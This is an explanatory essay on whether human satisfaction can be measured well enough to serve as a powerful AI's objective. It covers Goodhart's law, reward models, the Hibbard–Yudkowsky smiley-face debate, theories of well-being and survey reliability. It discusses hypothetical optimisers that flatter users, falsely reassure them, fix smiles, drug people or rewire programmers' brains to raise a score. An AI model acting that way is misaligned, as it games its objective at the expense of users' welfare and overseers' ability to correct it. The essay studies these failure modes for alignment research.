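# Measuring human satisfaction well enough to make it the objective of a powerful AI system

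## What does it mean to make human satisfaction a machine's objective?

Making human satisfaction a machine's objective means building or training the machine to raise some number that represents how satisfied people are. The proposal is appealing because a machine that could read the signs of satisfaction might not need a complete account of what is good for people, which nobody has written. People can usually tell whether they are content, and they show it in what they say, in their faces and in what they choose to do again. Researchers have argued over this proposal since at least 2001, mostly with superintelligence in mind, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Companies now routinely use a related but more modest method when they train chatbots partly on people's approval of the chatbots' answers.

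### An assistant and its score

Suppose a chatbot assistant answers questions and runs errands for ten million people. After some conversations it asks the user to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 10, and the company averages the ratings. A *measure* is any procedure like this that turns evidence about people's satisfaction into a number. The company presumably cares about its users' *true welfare*, meaning what is in fact good for them, whichever philosophical theory of welfare is right. The ratings often match true welfare. A user whose tax form the assistant filled in correctly is better off and gives a 9. But a user whom the assistant wrongly tells not to worry about a changing mole may give a 10 and be worse off for it. A *proxy* is a measure that someone uses in place of true welfare and that matches it only imperfectly.

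Now suppose the company trains the assistant to raise the average instead of only reading it. The average is then an *objective*, the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise. The assistant has become an *optimiser*, a system that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on its objective. Let W(a) be the true welfare that results from an action a, and M(a) the measured satisfaction. The company wants an action with a high W, but the optimiser picks the action with the highest M without using W in its search.

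How much this matters depends on *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard and how widely the optimiser searches. An assistant that drafts four replies and sends the one with the best predicted rating applies very little, and will probably send an ordinary good reply. An assistant applies a great deal if it can also choose when to ask for the rating, what to remind people of beforehand and what they come to expect from it over several years. It will find actions that nobody had in mind when choosing the survey question. Once someone makes a measure an objective, it tends to stop tracking what it stood for, a pattern usually called Goodhart's law.

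Real ratings are too scarce and slow for a search of this kind, since training may need verdicts on millions of replies. Developers therefore use a *reward model*, a second model that they train on people's judgements to predict how those people would rate an output, and then use as the objective. In a common recipe, people see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and developers adjust it until

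1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

comes close to the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B. Equal scores predict an even split; a lead of two points predicts that about 88 people in 100 will choose A. The developers then train the assistant to produce replies with a high r. This is training on human feedback, and it leaves two gaps between the assistant's objective and its users' welfare, one between r and the judgements people would actually give, the other between those judgements and how well off people are.

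An error in a satisfaction measure may do little harm when the measure only informs people's decisions, but it can do a lot when the measure is the objective of a system that acts on its own. Suppose the average rises from 7.8 to 8.4 after an update, and the product team finds that the new version flatters everyone. The team can discount the gain, undo the update or rewrite the question, because its members know and care about things the survey leaves out. For an optimiser whose objective is that average, the flattery is a success. There are intermediate cases, such as a team whose bonuses depend on the average, which will also drift towards flattery. The dispute that founded this subject was about the most extreme case, a system powerful enough to remake the world.

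### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed giving machines emotions, by which he meant values that reinforce some behaviour and discourage the rest. He preferred this to laws like Isaac Asimov's fictional ones, which forbid robots to harm people, because he thought laws were ambiguous and disliked the prospect of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into much more powerful machines as their source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are not. The powerful machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and the predictions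 would count as reward.

Hibbard's design is close to that of the assistant above. His recogniser serves as the reward model, using facial expressions instead of comparisons between replies. He also saw early on that a machine maximising average happiness might score better if unhappy people died. He therefore warned against any such single number and took as his model a mother who values each child and attends to the one in need.

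Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a book chapter that he circulated in draft in 2006. He asked whether a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human. If it did, a superintelligence rewarded by that network might fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He paired this with a story about a US Army network that was trained to spot camouflaged tanks, passed its tests and then failed at the Pentagon, because the photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny ones. Yudkowsky has never found the story's source and allows that it may be false. Even if it is, good results on training examples do not guarantee good results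 in different circumstances.

Hibbard replied within days in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), an email to several mailing lists. He complained that he had never proposed the kind of network the army used, and that a superintelligence would read human expressions better than people do and would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys. He also said that his ideas had changed. His 2004 paper had replaced the fixed recogniser with two learning processes. The first learns what human happiness is and is rewarded when people agree with it. The second learns how to behave and is rewarded when the first recognises happiness. *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a public statement, developed his second complaint, arguing that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

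In the same email thread, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that telling things apart is different from classifying them as someone wants. He pointed out that any computer can tell a smiley from a face because the pixels differ, but no pixel carries a label that marks the image as a good example. Suppose the training set holds three human smiles as positive examples and a collection of dogs, cats and boats as negative ones. These examples fit both a rule that counts the molecular smiley as positive and a rule that excludes it. Which rule the machine learns depends on how it generalises, not on how much computing power it has. His later essay *Magical Categories* calculates that a black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2 to the power of that number of ways to sort them into two classes. Any realistic set of labelled examples is consistent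 with an immense number of those sortings.

Nobody has yet thought about some of the open cases. In the essay's example, a machine could not learn from photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether it is murder to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage. No Greek faced the question, so the labels do not reflect the considerations that bear on it. Timing makes this worse, as Yudkowsky (2006) argued in an earlier message to Hibbard. A young machine cannot manufacture molecular smileys, so nobody can mark one as wrong. Once the machine can make them, it can make so many that the programmers' frowns count for little.

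Hibbard gave his best answer in the last of his emails (2006). People rely on one another's classifications all the time, and they agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent system will learn that consensus if it is rewarded for agreeing with humans' classifications. His claim about what machines can learn has held up well, but agreement has to reach the machine as some signal, and that signal is another proxy. Yudkowsky had already described the corresponding failure, in which the machine makes tiny speakers that chirp their approval.

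Near its end, *Magical Categories* supposes that Hibbard gets everything he asked for, a recogniser that matches his own judgement on every human facial expression. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is strong enough, it can fix people's faces in a permanent smile and mass-produce the result. The recogniser misclassifies nothing. Smiles were good evidence of happiness only while nobody had both the power and a reason to produce them some other way. The argument therefore holds however accurate the recogniser becomes, which makes it much stronger than the one about molecular smileys. The assistant has the same problem on a small scale, because a reward model that predicted ratings perfectly would still give the false reassurance about the mole a 10.

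In a message of 7 June 2006, Hibbard abandoned hard-wired recognition but still held that collective long-term human happiness should be the basic reward. He asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version, in which the system keeps relearning what happiness is, gives unhappiness extra weight and scores the dead as maximally unhappy, so that killing unhappy people never raises its reward. Yudkowsky dismissed these changes a little too quickly, since the rule about the dead does close a real loophole, though only the one Hibbard had thought of. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), places Yudkowsky at the forefront of those warning about machines whose instructions omit social norms. It also treats "corrupting the reward generator" as a problem in its own right and proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values of people at another.

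### Would an intelligent machine make such a mistake?

Richard Loosemore, of Wells College, revived the charge of contradiction in a more careful form in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014). The title refers to a scenario in which a computer built to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip. Loosemore observed that we would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this as benevolence, and asked why we should call the machine superintelligent. He argued that any capable system would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities can be wrong and that limited resources force it to cut its reasoning short. If its programmers protested that the drip was a design error, it would therefore have every reason to take them seriously. The scenario works only if the machine dismisses their protest. Loosemore called the hidden assumption the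 "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and concluded that a machine with such a flaw would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

The standard reply is that a machine can understand what people meant without being built to pursue it. Loosemore treats the drip as the result of a false belief about happiness, but a maximiser could choose it without that belief. It can accurately represent that its designers meant something else, but that knowledge alters its choices only if its objective gives weight to what they meant. Knowing that it is fallible gives it a reason to check whether the drip will raise the score, but not whether the score was the right one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Singularity Institute's successor, has compared this with human beings, who can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without coming to abhor contraceptives.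 The designers also cannot rely on the machine to correct its objective as it becomes wiser, because what it does with that wisdom depends on what they built in at the start.

Loosemore has a better point about checking. A designer could add code that compares the machine's plans with the programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had endorsed such checks in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why it would rewire them before consulting them. He is right if the machine must consult the programmers before every action, because it would then need their permission for the rewiring too, but Yudkowsky is right if their approval is instead a quantity to maximise. So intelligence alone does not make the machine safe, but some ways of using human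 judgement are much safer than others.

Language models have since strengthened the case that machines can learn what people value. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) distinguishes a system that understands human values, a function that states them in a form people can query, and a system that cares about them. He argues that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and would do so openly when asked, but he does not claim that it cared about human values. Models also learn human concepts earlier than Yudkowsky's machine, which learned from a few labelled examples and understood people too late for that to help. Joe Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that today's models absorb concepts such as honesty from vast amounts of text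 at the start of training. He adds that a system can know what such concepts mean without being motivated by them.

That largely vindicates Hibbard on recognition, since a current model asked whether a molecular smiley is a happy person will say no. But better recognition doesn't fix the perfect smile detector, whose fault was not in recognition. Francis Heylighen sides with the critics of the smiley scenario and holds that language models have no goals of their own, but even he accepts in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that *reward hacking*, scoring well on an objective without producing what the designers wanted, is a real problem.

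Anyone who still wants to make satisfaction the objective of a powerful system must meet three demands. The measure must track true welfare, including in situations the training examples never covered. It must withstand manipulation of the people who give the ratings and of the process that turns their ratings into a score, whether by the system itself or by outsiders using an opening it leaves. And the operators must be able to notice that the measure is wrong and replace it, which matters more the less sure they are of having met the first two demands. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an imaginary genie that takes one set of moral principles and enforces it to the letter throughout the universe until the end of time. The genie's owner has to get the principles right the first time, whereas the assistant's company can live with a mediocre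 survey question as long as it can withdraw it.

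## What exactly would the measure have to measure?

A measure can track true welfare only if its designers know what true welfare is, and philosophers have not settled that. Philosophers usually call it well-being, which the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines as what is good for someone in itself, unlike wealth, which is good only for what it brings. Even if engineers could measure any fact about a person's mind or circumstances without error, they would still have to decide which fact to put in the objective.

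### Four quantities and four hard cases

There are four main candidates. According to *hedonism*, a person's welfare is the pleasantness of her experience summed over her life, with unpleasant experience counted as negative. A *life-satisfaction theory* defines welfare as how favourably she judges her life as a whole, by her own standards. A *desire theory* defines it as the extent to which she gets what she wants, whether or not she knows she has got it. According to an *objective list theory*, certain things such as health, friendship and knowledge are good for her even if she neither wants nor enjoys them. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix Derek Parfit published in 1984, made hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories the standard classification. Life satisfaction has more supporters among survey researchers than among philosophers.

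The word "satisfaction" can mean any of these. A customer is satisfied because of something they feel or judge, while a desire is satisfied when what the person wanted happens, even if the person never learns of it.

Philosophers test the theories on imagined lives that are high on some of the four quantities and low on others. A woman spends her life attached to a machine that makes her believe she is writing a great novel. A businessman is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. A poor, sick and overworked man has learned to expect nothing better and is content. An addict wakes every morning craving a drug that gives him no pleasure, and he always gets it at once.

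| | Pleasant experience | Judgement of one's life | Fulfilled desires | List of goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in the machine | Excellent life | Excellent life | Poor, if she wanted to write a novel and not just to seem to | Poor |
| Deceived businessman | As good as if it were all true | As good as if it were all true | Worse, because he wanted real love and respect | Worse |
| Contented poor man | Good | Good | Good, because he wants little | Bad |
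| Addict | No better or worse | A little worse, if he regrets the addiction | Better if every desire counts, worse if only his wishes about his whole life do | No better |

### Pleasant experience

An optimiser that measured everyone's pleasure perfectly and maximised the total would probably abandon the ordinary causes of pleasure, which are slow and unreliable. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes one alternative, in which neuropsychologists stimulate your brain while you float in a tank, so that you seem to be writing a novel or making a friend. You choose the experiences beforehand and forget, once inside, that you are in a tank. Nozick expected people to refuse because they want to do things and not just experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody has manufactured.

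The optimiser would produce plain bliss instead of the simulated experience of writing a novel if bliss scored higher. Inglis (2021) asked participants at a Chinese university about a similar future, in which a machine keeps every sentient being on a constant heroin-like high with no simulated world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future to aim for, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

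A consistent hedonist should accept this outcome, and can argue that other people's revulsion is poor evidence against it. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's case to 79 students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Felipe De Brigard had earlier asked the reverse question. He had 24 students imagine learning that their present life was a simulation, and asked whether they would leave it for a real life in a maximum-security prison. Only 3 would. When the real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, only half would leave. De Brigard and Weijers both attributed these answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers's *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013) illustrates the bias with students who received either a mug or a chocolate bar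 at random. Only about 10% took a free chance to swap, though roughly half should have preferred the other gift.

De Brigard's version only makes the machine the status quo, so Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. His participants advised a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half far more. About 55% said the machine would be better for him. In his later slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers breaks down the 40-point rise in support for the machine since Nozick's version. Neutralising the status quo accounts for 12 points, choosing for a stranger for another 12, and removing irrelevant distractions for 16. By these figures, status quo bias in the strict sense explains less than a third of the change.

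The change also helps the hedonist less than it seems to. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone who values reality, but values pleasure more, would also send the stranger to the more enjoyable machine. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland offered no option for "equally good". But Rowland did ask people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 would have wanted that option. A second objection is harder to answer. Anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose reality if they can do so without losing any pleasure, so the result cannot show how much pleasure people would give up for it.

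People seem to prefer reality largely because of their ties to other people. In results from Weijers's slides, 42% of 140 American adults thought they should accept a permanent place in an experience machine, but 68% of another 101 did when all their family and friends were already in machines of their own. People also object less to a mood-lifting pill, which is closer to the dopamine drip that Loosemore discussed. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Philosophers do not seem to be more reliable judges. Löhr found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had ignored or added to the terms of the thought experiment, compared with 39% of laypeople.

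I would conclude from this that the experience machine does not refute hedonism, as textbooks long claimed it did.

This still falls far short of justifying an AI system that acts on hedonism. Even in Weijers's case where respondents judged for a stranger, about 45% thought the real life was better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* recommends a different defence, which grants that the intuition is powerful and explains it. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, and those who believe that novels and friendships matter for their own sake enjoy them more. The belief could therefore be useful without being true. This is a respectable defence of the theory, but it doesn't protect against the optimiser, because the belief is useful only while pleasure depends on absorbing activities. A machine that can supply pleasure directly can do so without the belief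 or the friendships.

Even a perfect measure of pleasure would be hard to define. Parfit denied that quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have any distinctive feeling in common. They are alike in that people want these experiences while having them. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to confused euphoria. A machine that maximised euphoria would have drugged him. It would have had to measure what he wanted, as well as how he felt, to respect his choice.

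### A person's judgement of her own life

The best argument for measuring how people judge their own lives is that such a measure could respect Freud's choice. People weigh comfort, work and family differently, and a life-satisfaction theory lets each of them set the weights. But an optimiser can raise a person's judgement by improving the life or by lowering the standard, and the second will often be easier. The optimiser could also keep the businessman's family and colleagues pretending convincingly until he dies.

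People's standards can fall without any machine lowering them. In *The Standard of Living* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen asked whether a man who is poor, exploited and ill can be doing well just because religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made him content. He also observed that people can learn to be happy without something and go on valuing it, so their contentment does not show that they have stopped caring about it. Measuring desires instead has a similar problem, since the downtrodden "come to lack the courage to desire" what luckier people expect as a matter of course.

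Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances. Jon Elster's book on them, *Sour Grapes* (1983), takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti found the abuse painful, so a measure of experience would have registered some of the harm. But she seems to have thought of it at first as part of a woman's lot, and only later as a violation of her rights. An accurate survey would have recorded both views without showing which to trust.

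Some adaptation is sensible. A runner who loses a leg and comes to care about other things is not mistaken about his life, and discounting his contentment would be insulting. Elster therefore distinguished people who deliberately reshape their wants from people whose wants change without their noticing. L. W. Sumner, who defends a life-satisfaction theory, counts only satisfaction that is informed and autonomous. Both conditions concern how a person arrived at her judgement, which a rating from 1 to 10 does not reveal.

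### Getting what one wants

Desire theories do better with deception. Parfit sets aside desires that have nothing to do with one's own life. If you want a sick stranger you met on a train to recover, and he does so years later without your knowledge, your life has not gone better. But if you want not to be deceived, being deceived is bad for you even if you never find out. The theory also explains why most people should stay out of Nozick's machine, since they want to write the novel, not just seem to. But it implies that the machine is best for the minority who want to plug in. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, is among those who doubt that desire theories escape the objection.

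This gain makes measurement harder, because even perfect knowledge of the businessman's mind would not reveal whether his wife loves him. Measuring whether desires are fulfilled requires examining the world as well as the person, whose own report may be wrong.

Parfit's example of a drug addict shows that an optimiser with even a perfect measure of this kind would have reason to addict everyone, as long as it could guarantee the supply. Suppose the addict's craving each morning has a strength of 9, and his wish to be free of the addiction has a strength of 5. Under a theory that adds up all desires, which Parfit calls summative, each injection adds 9 to his total. Even if the frustrated wish subtracts 5 afresh every day, the total still rises by 4 daily. Yet the injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and he would rather never have started.

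Parfit shows that a measure can't ignore every desire that a person would prefer not to have. People in agony would prefer not to have their desire for the agony to stop, but that desire surely counts. He favours a *global* theory, which considers only preferences about one's whole life or a large part of it. On this theory, the addict is better off without the drug, because that is the life the addict prefers.

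Global preferences can change too. A drug that also made the addict glad to be an addict would remove the regret that Parfit's answer relies on. A forum post, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, describes a pill that makes a happy person abandon her career, her goals and the people she loves, and leaves her more satisfied over her lifetime. She should take it if more satisfaction is always better. But if her present attachments give her a reason to refuse, the theory must explain why her current desires outrank the ones she would have afterwards.

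### What people would want if they knew more

The usual fix is to count *informed desires*, the ones a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. These facts must not include value judgements, or the theory would assume what it is supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the fix is needed with the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He is offered work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery and chooses to stay, but he has no idea what the alternatives are like. Because his preference concerns his whole life, Parfit's global theory implies that staying is best for him, yet he might be much better off as a gardener.

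Informed desires are what a person would want, and how strongly, if she were fully informed. They are probably the most attractive target for anyone who wants a machine to defer to people without indulging their mistakes, but they cannot be observed directly. A person's words and choices are evidence of her current desires. Nobody has ever been fully informed about the lives open to her, so designers have no record of informed desires to check a measure against. They would have to infer these desires with a model, and many models that agree about the choices people have actually made would disagree about the choices people would make with full knowledge.

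The problem is harder in Parfit's example, where he can spend an evening at a party or at home reading *King Lear* and will be glad of whichever he chooses. To find out which evening is better, we would have to compare how glad he would be after each, but only one of them happens. He could try the other the next week, but nobody can do that with a childhood, a marriage or a religion. A monk who spends ten years as a gardener to compare the two lives is no longer the person who was deciding between them.

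Information may not help the contented poor man either, since he may already know how the rich live and lack only hope. Sen's standard is what people would value on "serious and fearless reflection", which adds fearlessness as a further condition, and nobody can observe whether it is met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on a genuine desire theory, giving the monk a garden does him no good until he wants one. A machine that served his informed desires would therefore have a reason to change his present ones, and it might not do so by honest teaching.

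Full information does not guarantee sensible desires. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and Parfit supposes that this man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics instead. Parfit also imagines someone who knows every alternative and most wants to hurt others without being detected. Some philosophers accept that these lives would be best for the people who want them. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick disagreed and required that desires also be "in harmony with reason". But applying this requirement means judging which things are worth wanting, which the appeal to desire was meant to avoid.

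### A list of goods

That judgement is explicit in objective list theories. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. His bads include being deceived or manipulated. Nozick came close to this view when he returned to his experience machine in 1989. He argued that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters.

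Sen's version lists what people manage to do and be, which he calls *functionings*, and what they are able to do and be, which he calls *capabilities*. He compares two poor people, one of whom has more money and eats more food but is more undernourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasite. Sen concludes that a person's standard of living is the life she can lead, not the goods she owns or the pleasure she takes in them.

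Lists give the verdicts most people want in all four hard cases. Their weakness is that an optimiser might force the goods on people, arranging friendships they find tedious and educating them against their will. The standard complaint is that such theories are elitist. Defenders reply that an elitist theory could still be true, and that a person can accept it while opposing any interference in other people's lives. But a machine with the list as its objective would have no such restraint unless its designers added one. Putting autonomy on the list would help. So would rewarding capabilities instead of functionings, because forcing people to use their abilities would then not raise the machine's score. Someone would still have to choose the items and their weights, and the objective would not protect any good they forgot.

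Parfit ends with a compromise, in which what is good for people is to have things like knowledge, love and rational activity while strongly wanting them. Either half without the other may be worth little or nothing. This is the most promising of the objectives considered here, since neither the bliss machine nor compulsory education would score well on it. It is also the hardest to measure, because it requires evidence about both the person's attitude and her actual circumstances, and a satisfaction score could supply only part of that.

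### Why the theories agree until someone maximises

In ordinary life it seldom matters which theory is right. A woman who recovers from a painful illness feels better, judges her life more favourably, gets something she wanted and is healthier. On all four theories, the assistant benefits its users when it fills in their tax forms correctly and, once the consequences are counted, harms the user it falsely reassures about the mole.

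This agreement depends on the fact that most people cannot adjust their own pleasure directly. They get it from friends, work and health, which they also want and which appear on most lists. A powerful optimiser can search for cases where the theories disagree. Maximising pleasure might leave people in tanks, feeling constant bliss, and maximising favourable judgements might leave them delighted with very little. Maximising the sum of satisfied desires could produce a population of addicts with a steady supply of drugs, and maximising the items on a badly drawn list could produce healthy, learned people who hate their lives. Supporters of each theory would regard most of the other outcomes as disasters.

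Sen uses a cautious rule for comparing lives that contain several goods. One life is better than another if it has more of some good and no less of any, and otherwise the two are unranked. Applied to the four theories, the rule counts a change as an improvement if it makes a life better on at least one of them and worse on none. Curing the illness clearly qualifies, but the rule would leave unranked the experience machine and many of the drastic changes that only a very powerful system could make.

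## How accurately can satisfaction be measured today?

Survey researchers have standard instruments for two of the four quantities that philosophers identify with welfare. They can ask people to judge their lives as a whole, or ask how they feel at particular moments. Neither question measures the other two quantities, the fulfilment of a person's desires and the possession of a list of goods, which also depend on facts outside the person's mind. The instruments are better than sceptics once supposed, but a larger sample averages out only their random errors, not the errors that everyone shares.

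### Asking people how they are

The most common measure is a single question about life as a whole, answered from 0 to 10. The psychologist Hadley Cantril asked Americans a version of it in 1959, and the polling company Gallup still uses his wording around the world. The interviewer describes a ladder whose top step is "the best possible life for you" and whose bottom step is the worst, and asks which step the person stands on at present (Prati and Senik, 2026, *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*). Other surveys ask how satisfied people are with their lives nowadays. The question takes seconds, and *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (Plant, 2024) reports that between 96% and 99% of people in household surveys answer it. British government guidance encourages officials to assess a policy's costs and benefits partly by its effect on the answers.

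Researchers who care more about feelings than about judgements can use experience sampling. They prompt people by phone at random moments to report how they feel and what they are doing. People don't have to remember anything, which removes one source of error. But they ignore their phones while driving, arguing or crying, so the missing moments are not a random selection.

The day reconstruction method, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced in 2004, is a cheaper substitute for asking people how they feel throughout the day. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and rate several feelings for each one. An episode's net affect is the average rating of its positive feelings minus the average rating of its negative ones. Researchers then average net affect over the day, weighting each episode by its length. Someone whose net affect is −1 during two hours of commuting, +1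 during six hours of work and +4 during four hours with friends has an average of (−2 + 6 + 16) / 12, or about +1.7.

The two approaches can lead to different recommendations. Alan Krueger and David Schkade found that income is much more closely related to life satisfaction than to net affect, so how much money seems to matter depends partly on which measure is used.

### Random errors and shared ones

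Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the answers the same people give on two occasions, close enough together that their lives have probably changed little. A value of 1 means that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. The psychology blog Replication Index reports a reliability of 0.82 for the Satisfaction With Life Scale, a five-statement questionnaire that Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985. Single questions are less reliable. Krueger and Schkade interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart, and found correlations of 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for net affect.

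If answers in a population have a standard deviation of 2 points, 0.59 means that the temporary part of an answer has a standard deviation of 2 × √(1 − 0.59), or about 1.3 points. A woman whose settled level is 7 will often answer 6 or 8 because of her mood that day or a hasty choice. Averaging the answers of 10,000 women shrinks this error to about a hundredth of a point.

Question order can produce an error that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone showing that people report lower life satisfaction when asked about politics first. Deaton had earlier found this in Gallup's daily survey of Americans, where the political questions lowered the average by more than the 2008 financial crisis did. Keeping the order fixed makes averages comparable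 from year to year, but it doesn't show which order gives the right answer.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) cites research showing that people who report low satisfaction with their jobs or housing are more likely to leave them later, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. The paper treats this as evidence that people use the numbers sensibly.

Changes in one person's score are much less informative. Prati and Senik followed 990 British residents for a year and asked them whether they had become more or less satisfied with their lives. Changes in their scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with their answers. In a large German panel, income changes and major events such as marriage, widowhood and losing a job together explained about 1% of the variation in how scores changed from year to year. Some of the rest must reflect real events that the researchers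 did not record. Still, an assistant with ten million users could measure their average satisfaction very precisely without being able to tell reliably whether a particular user's life was improving.

### When equally satisfied people answer 5 and 7

Suppose a gauge could read satisfaction directly, and Ana and Ben both stood at 35 on it. The worst life Ana can imagine would read 0 and the best 70, so she rates her own life 5 out of 10. Ben's worst life would also read 0, but the best he can imagine would read only 50, so he rates his life 7.

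Ana and Ben both use the scale *linearly*, which means that all the steps on a person's scale cover the same distance on the gauge. Each step is 7 units for Ana and 5 for Ben. But their answers are not *comparable between people*, because the same satisfaction produces different numbers. A gain of 5 units would raise Ben's answer by 1 point and Ana's by 0.7. Answers are *comparable over time* if a number keeps the same meaning for the same person. Ana's answers would not be comparable over time if the best life she could imagine fell to 50 on the gauge, because her answer would rise from 5 to 7 while the gauge stayed at 35.

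Plant (2020) points out in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* that changes can be comparable even when levels are not. If Ben's scale had run from −14 to 56, he would still have answered 7, but each step on it would have been as large as a step on Ana's. Researchers could then have compared how much a policy helped each of them, but not who was worse off to begin with.

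Nobody has such a gauge, so Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, looked for differences in scale use on questions where the right answer should be the same for everyone. They asked 3,358 American online workers to rate, from 0 to 100, how dark a circle was, how curved a line was and how large a region on an invented map was. Other questions asked them to rate a described situation, such as having a poor memory. Each person answered 18 of these calibration questions and 33 about their own well-being. Someone who rates every circle as darker than other people do may tend to choose high numbers.

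The researchers summarised each person's habits in two quantities, a shift and a stretch:

answer = 60 + shift + stretch × (common value − 60)

The common value is what the average respondent would report for the same thing. Shifts had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and the stretch was between 0.4 and 1.6 for 95% of people. If shifts follow a bell curve, as the researchers assumed, about one in fourteen pairs of people with an identical satisfaction of 60 would answer at least 20 points apart, which is the gap between Ana and Ben. This estimate includes only habits that carry over from topic to topic, which made up about three-fifths of all differences in scale use. Random slips add further variation.

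Traits such as age, income and education explained only 7% of the variation in shifts and 14% of the variation in stretches, so differences in scale use will mostly cancel out when large groups are compared. Adjusting for scale use hardly changed which traits were associated with life satisfaction, but it changed several of the results for anxiety.

The adjustment had its largest effect on estimates of inequality. Removing response errors and differences in how people use the scale cut the variance in well-being between people by more than half. Hibbard wanted his machine to give extra weight to unhappiness, and if it used raw scores, it would give too much weight to people who are no less happy than others but rate themselves more harshly.

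The evidence that people's habits in rating circles carry over to their ratings of well-being is fairly weak. Their average ratings on the visual questions had a correlation of only 0.12 with their average ratings of well-being. The correlation was 0.39 for the described situations, but people may have filled in missing details from their own lives, which would inflate the correlation.

### Are the steps equal?

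Ana and Ben at least had equal steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested whether real people do. A scale from 0 to 10 has ten gaps between neighbouring answers, and the researchers measured unevenness as

C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest standard deviation possible)

In April 2026, 1,127 British and American adults rated their lives and then moved sliders to show how far apart they had taken the numbers on the scale to be. The sliders started in random positions so that evenly spaced answers would not just reflect the starting layout. C measures how unequal the gaps between the numbers are, from 0 if they are all equal to 1 if a single gap covers the whole range. Among those who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average C was about 0.17, and most estimates from three other methods were lower. Very few people had a C above 0.5, and around 36% said they had wanted equal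 gaps.

The researchers then re-ran over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 economics papers. For each estimate, they looked for the mildest distortion of the scale that would overturn it while keeping the answers in order. Of the 28,522 estimates in 73 papers on well-being, 60% could change sign under some distortion, and 25% could do so under one no stronger than people's average departure from equal steps. These percentages are worst cases, because the search picks the distortion that does the most damage. Distortions this mild could reverse almost none of the statistically significant estimates on which the papers based their conclusions. But about 85% of results with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose their significance.

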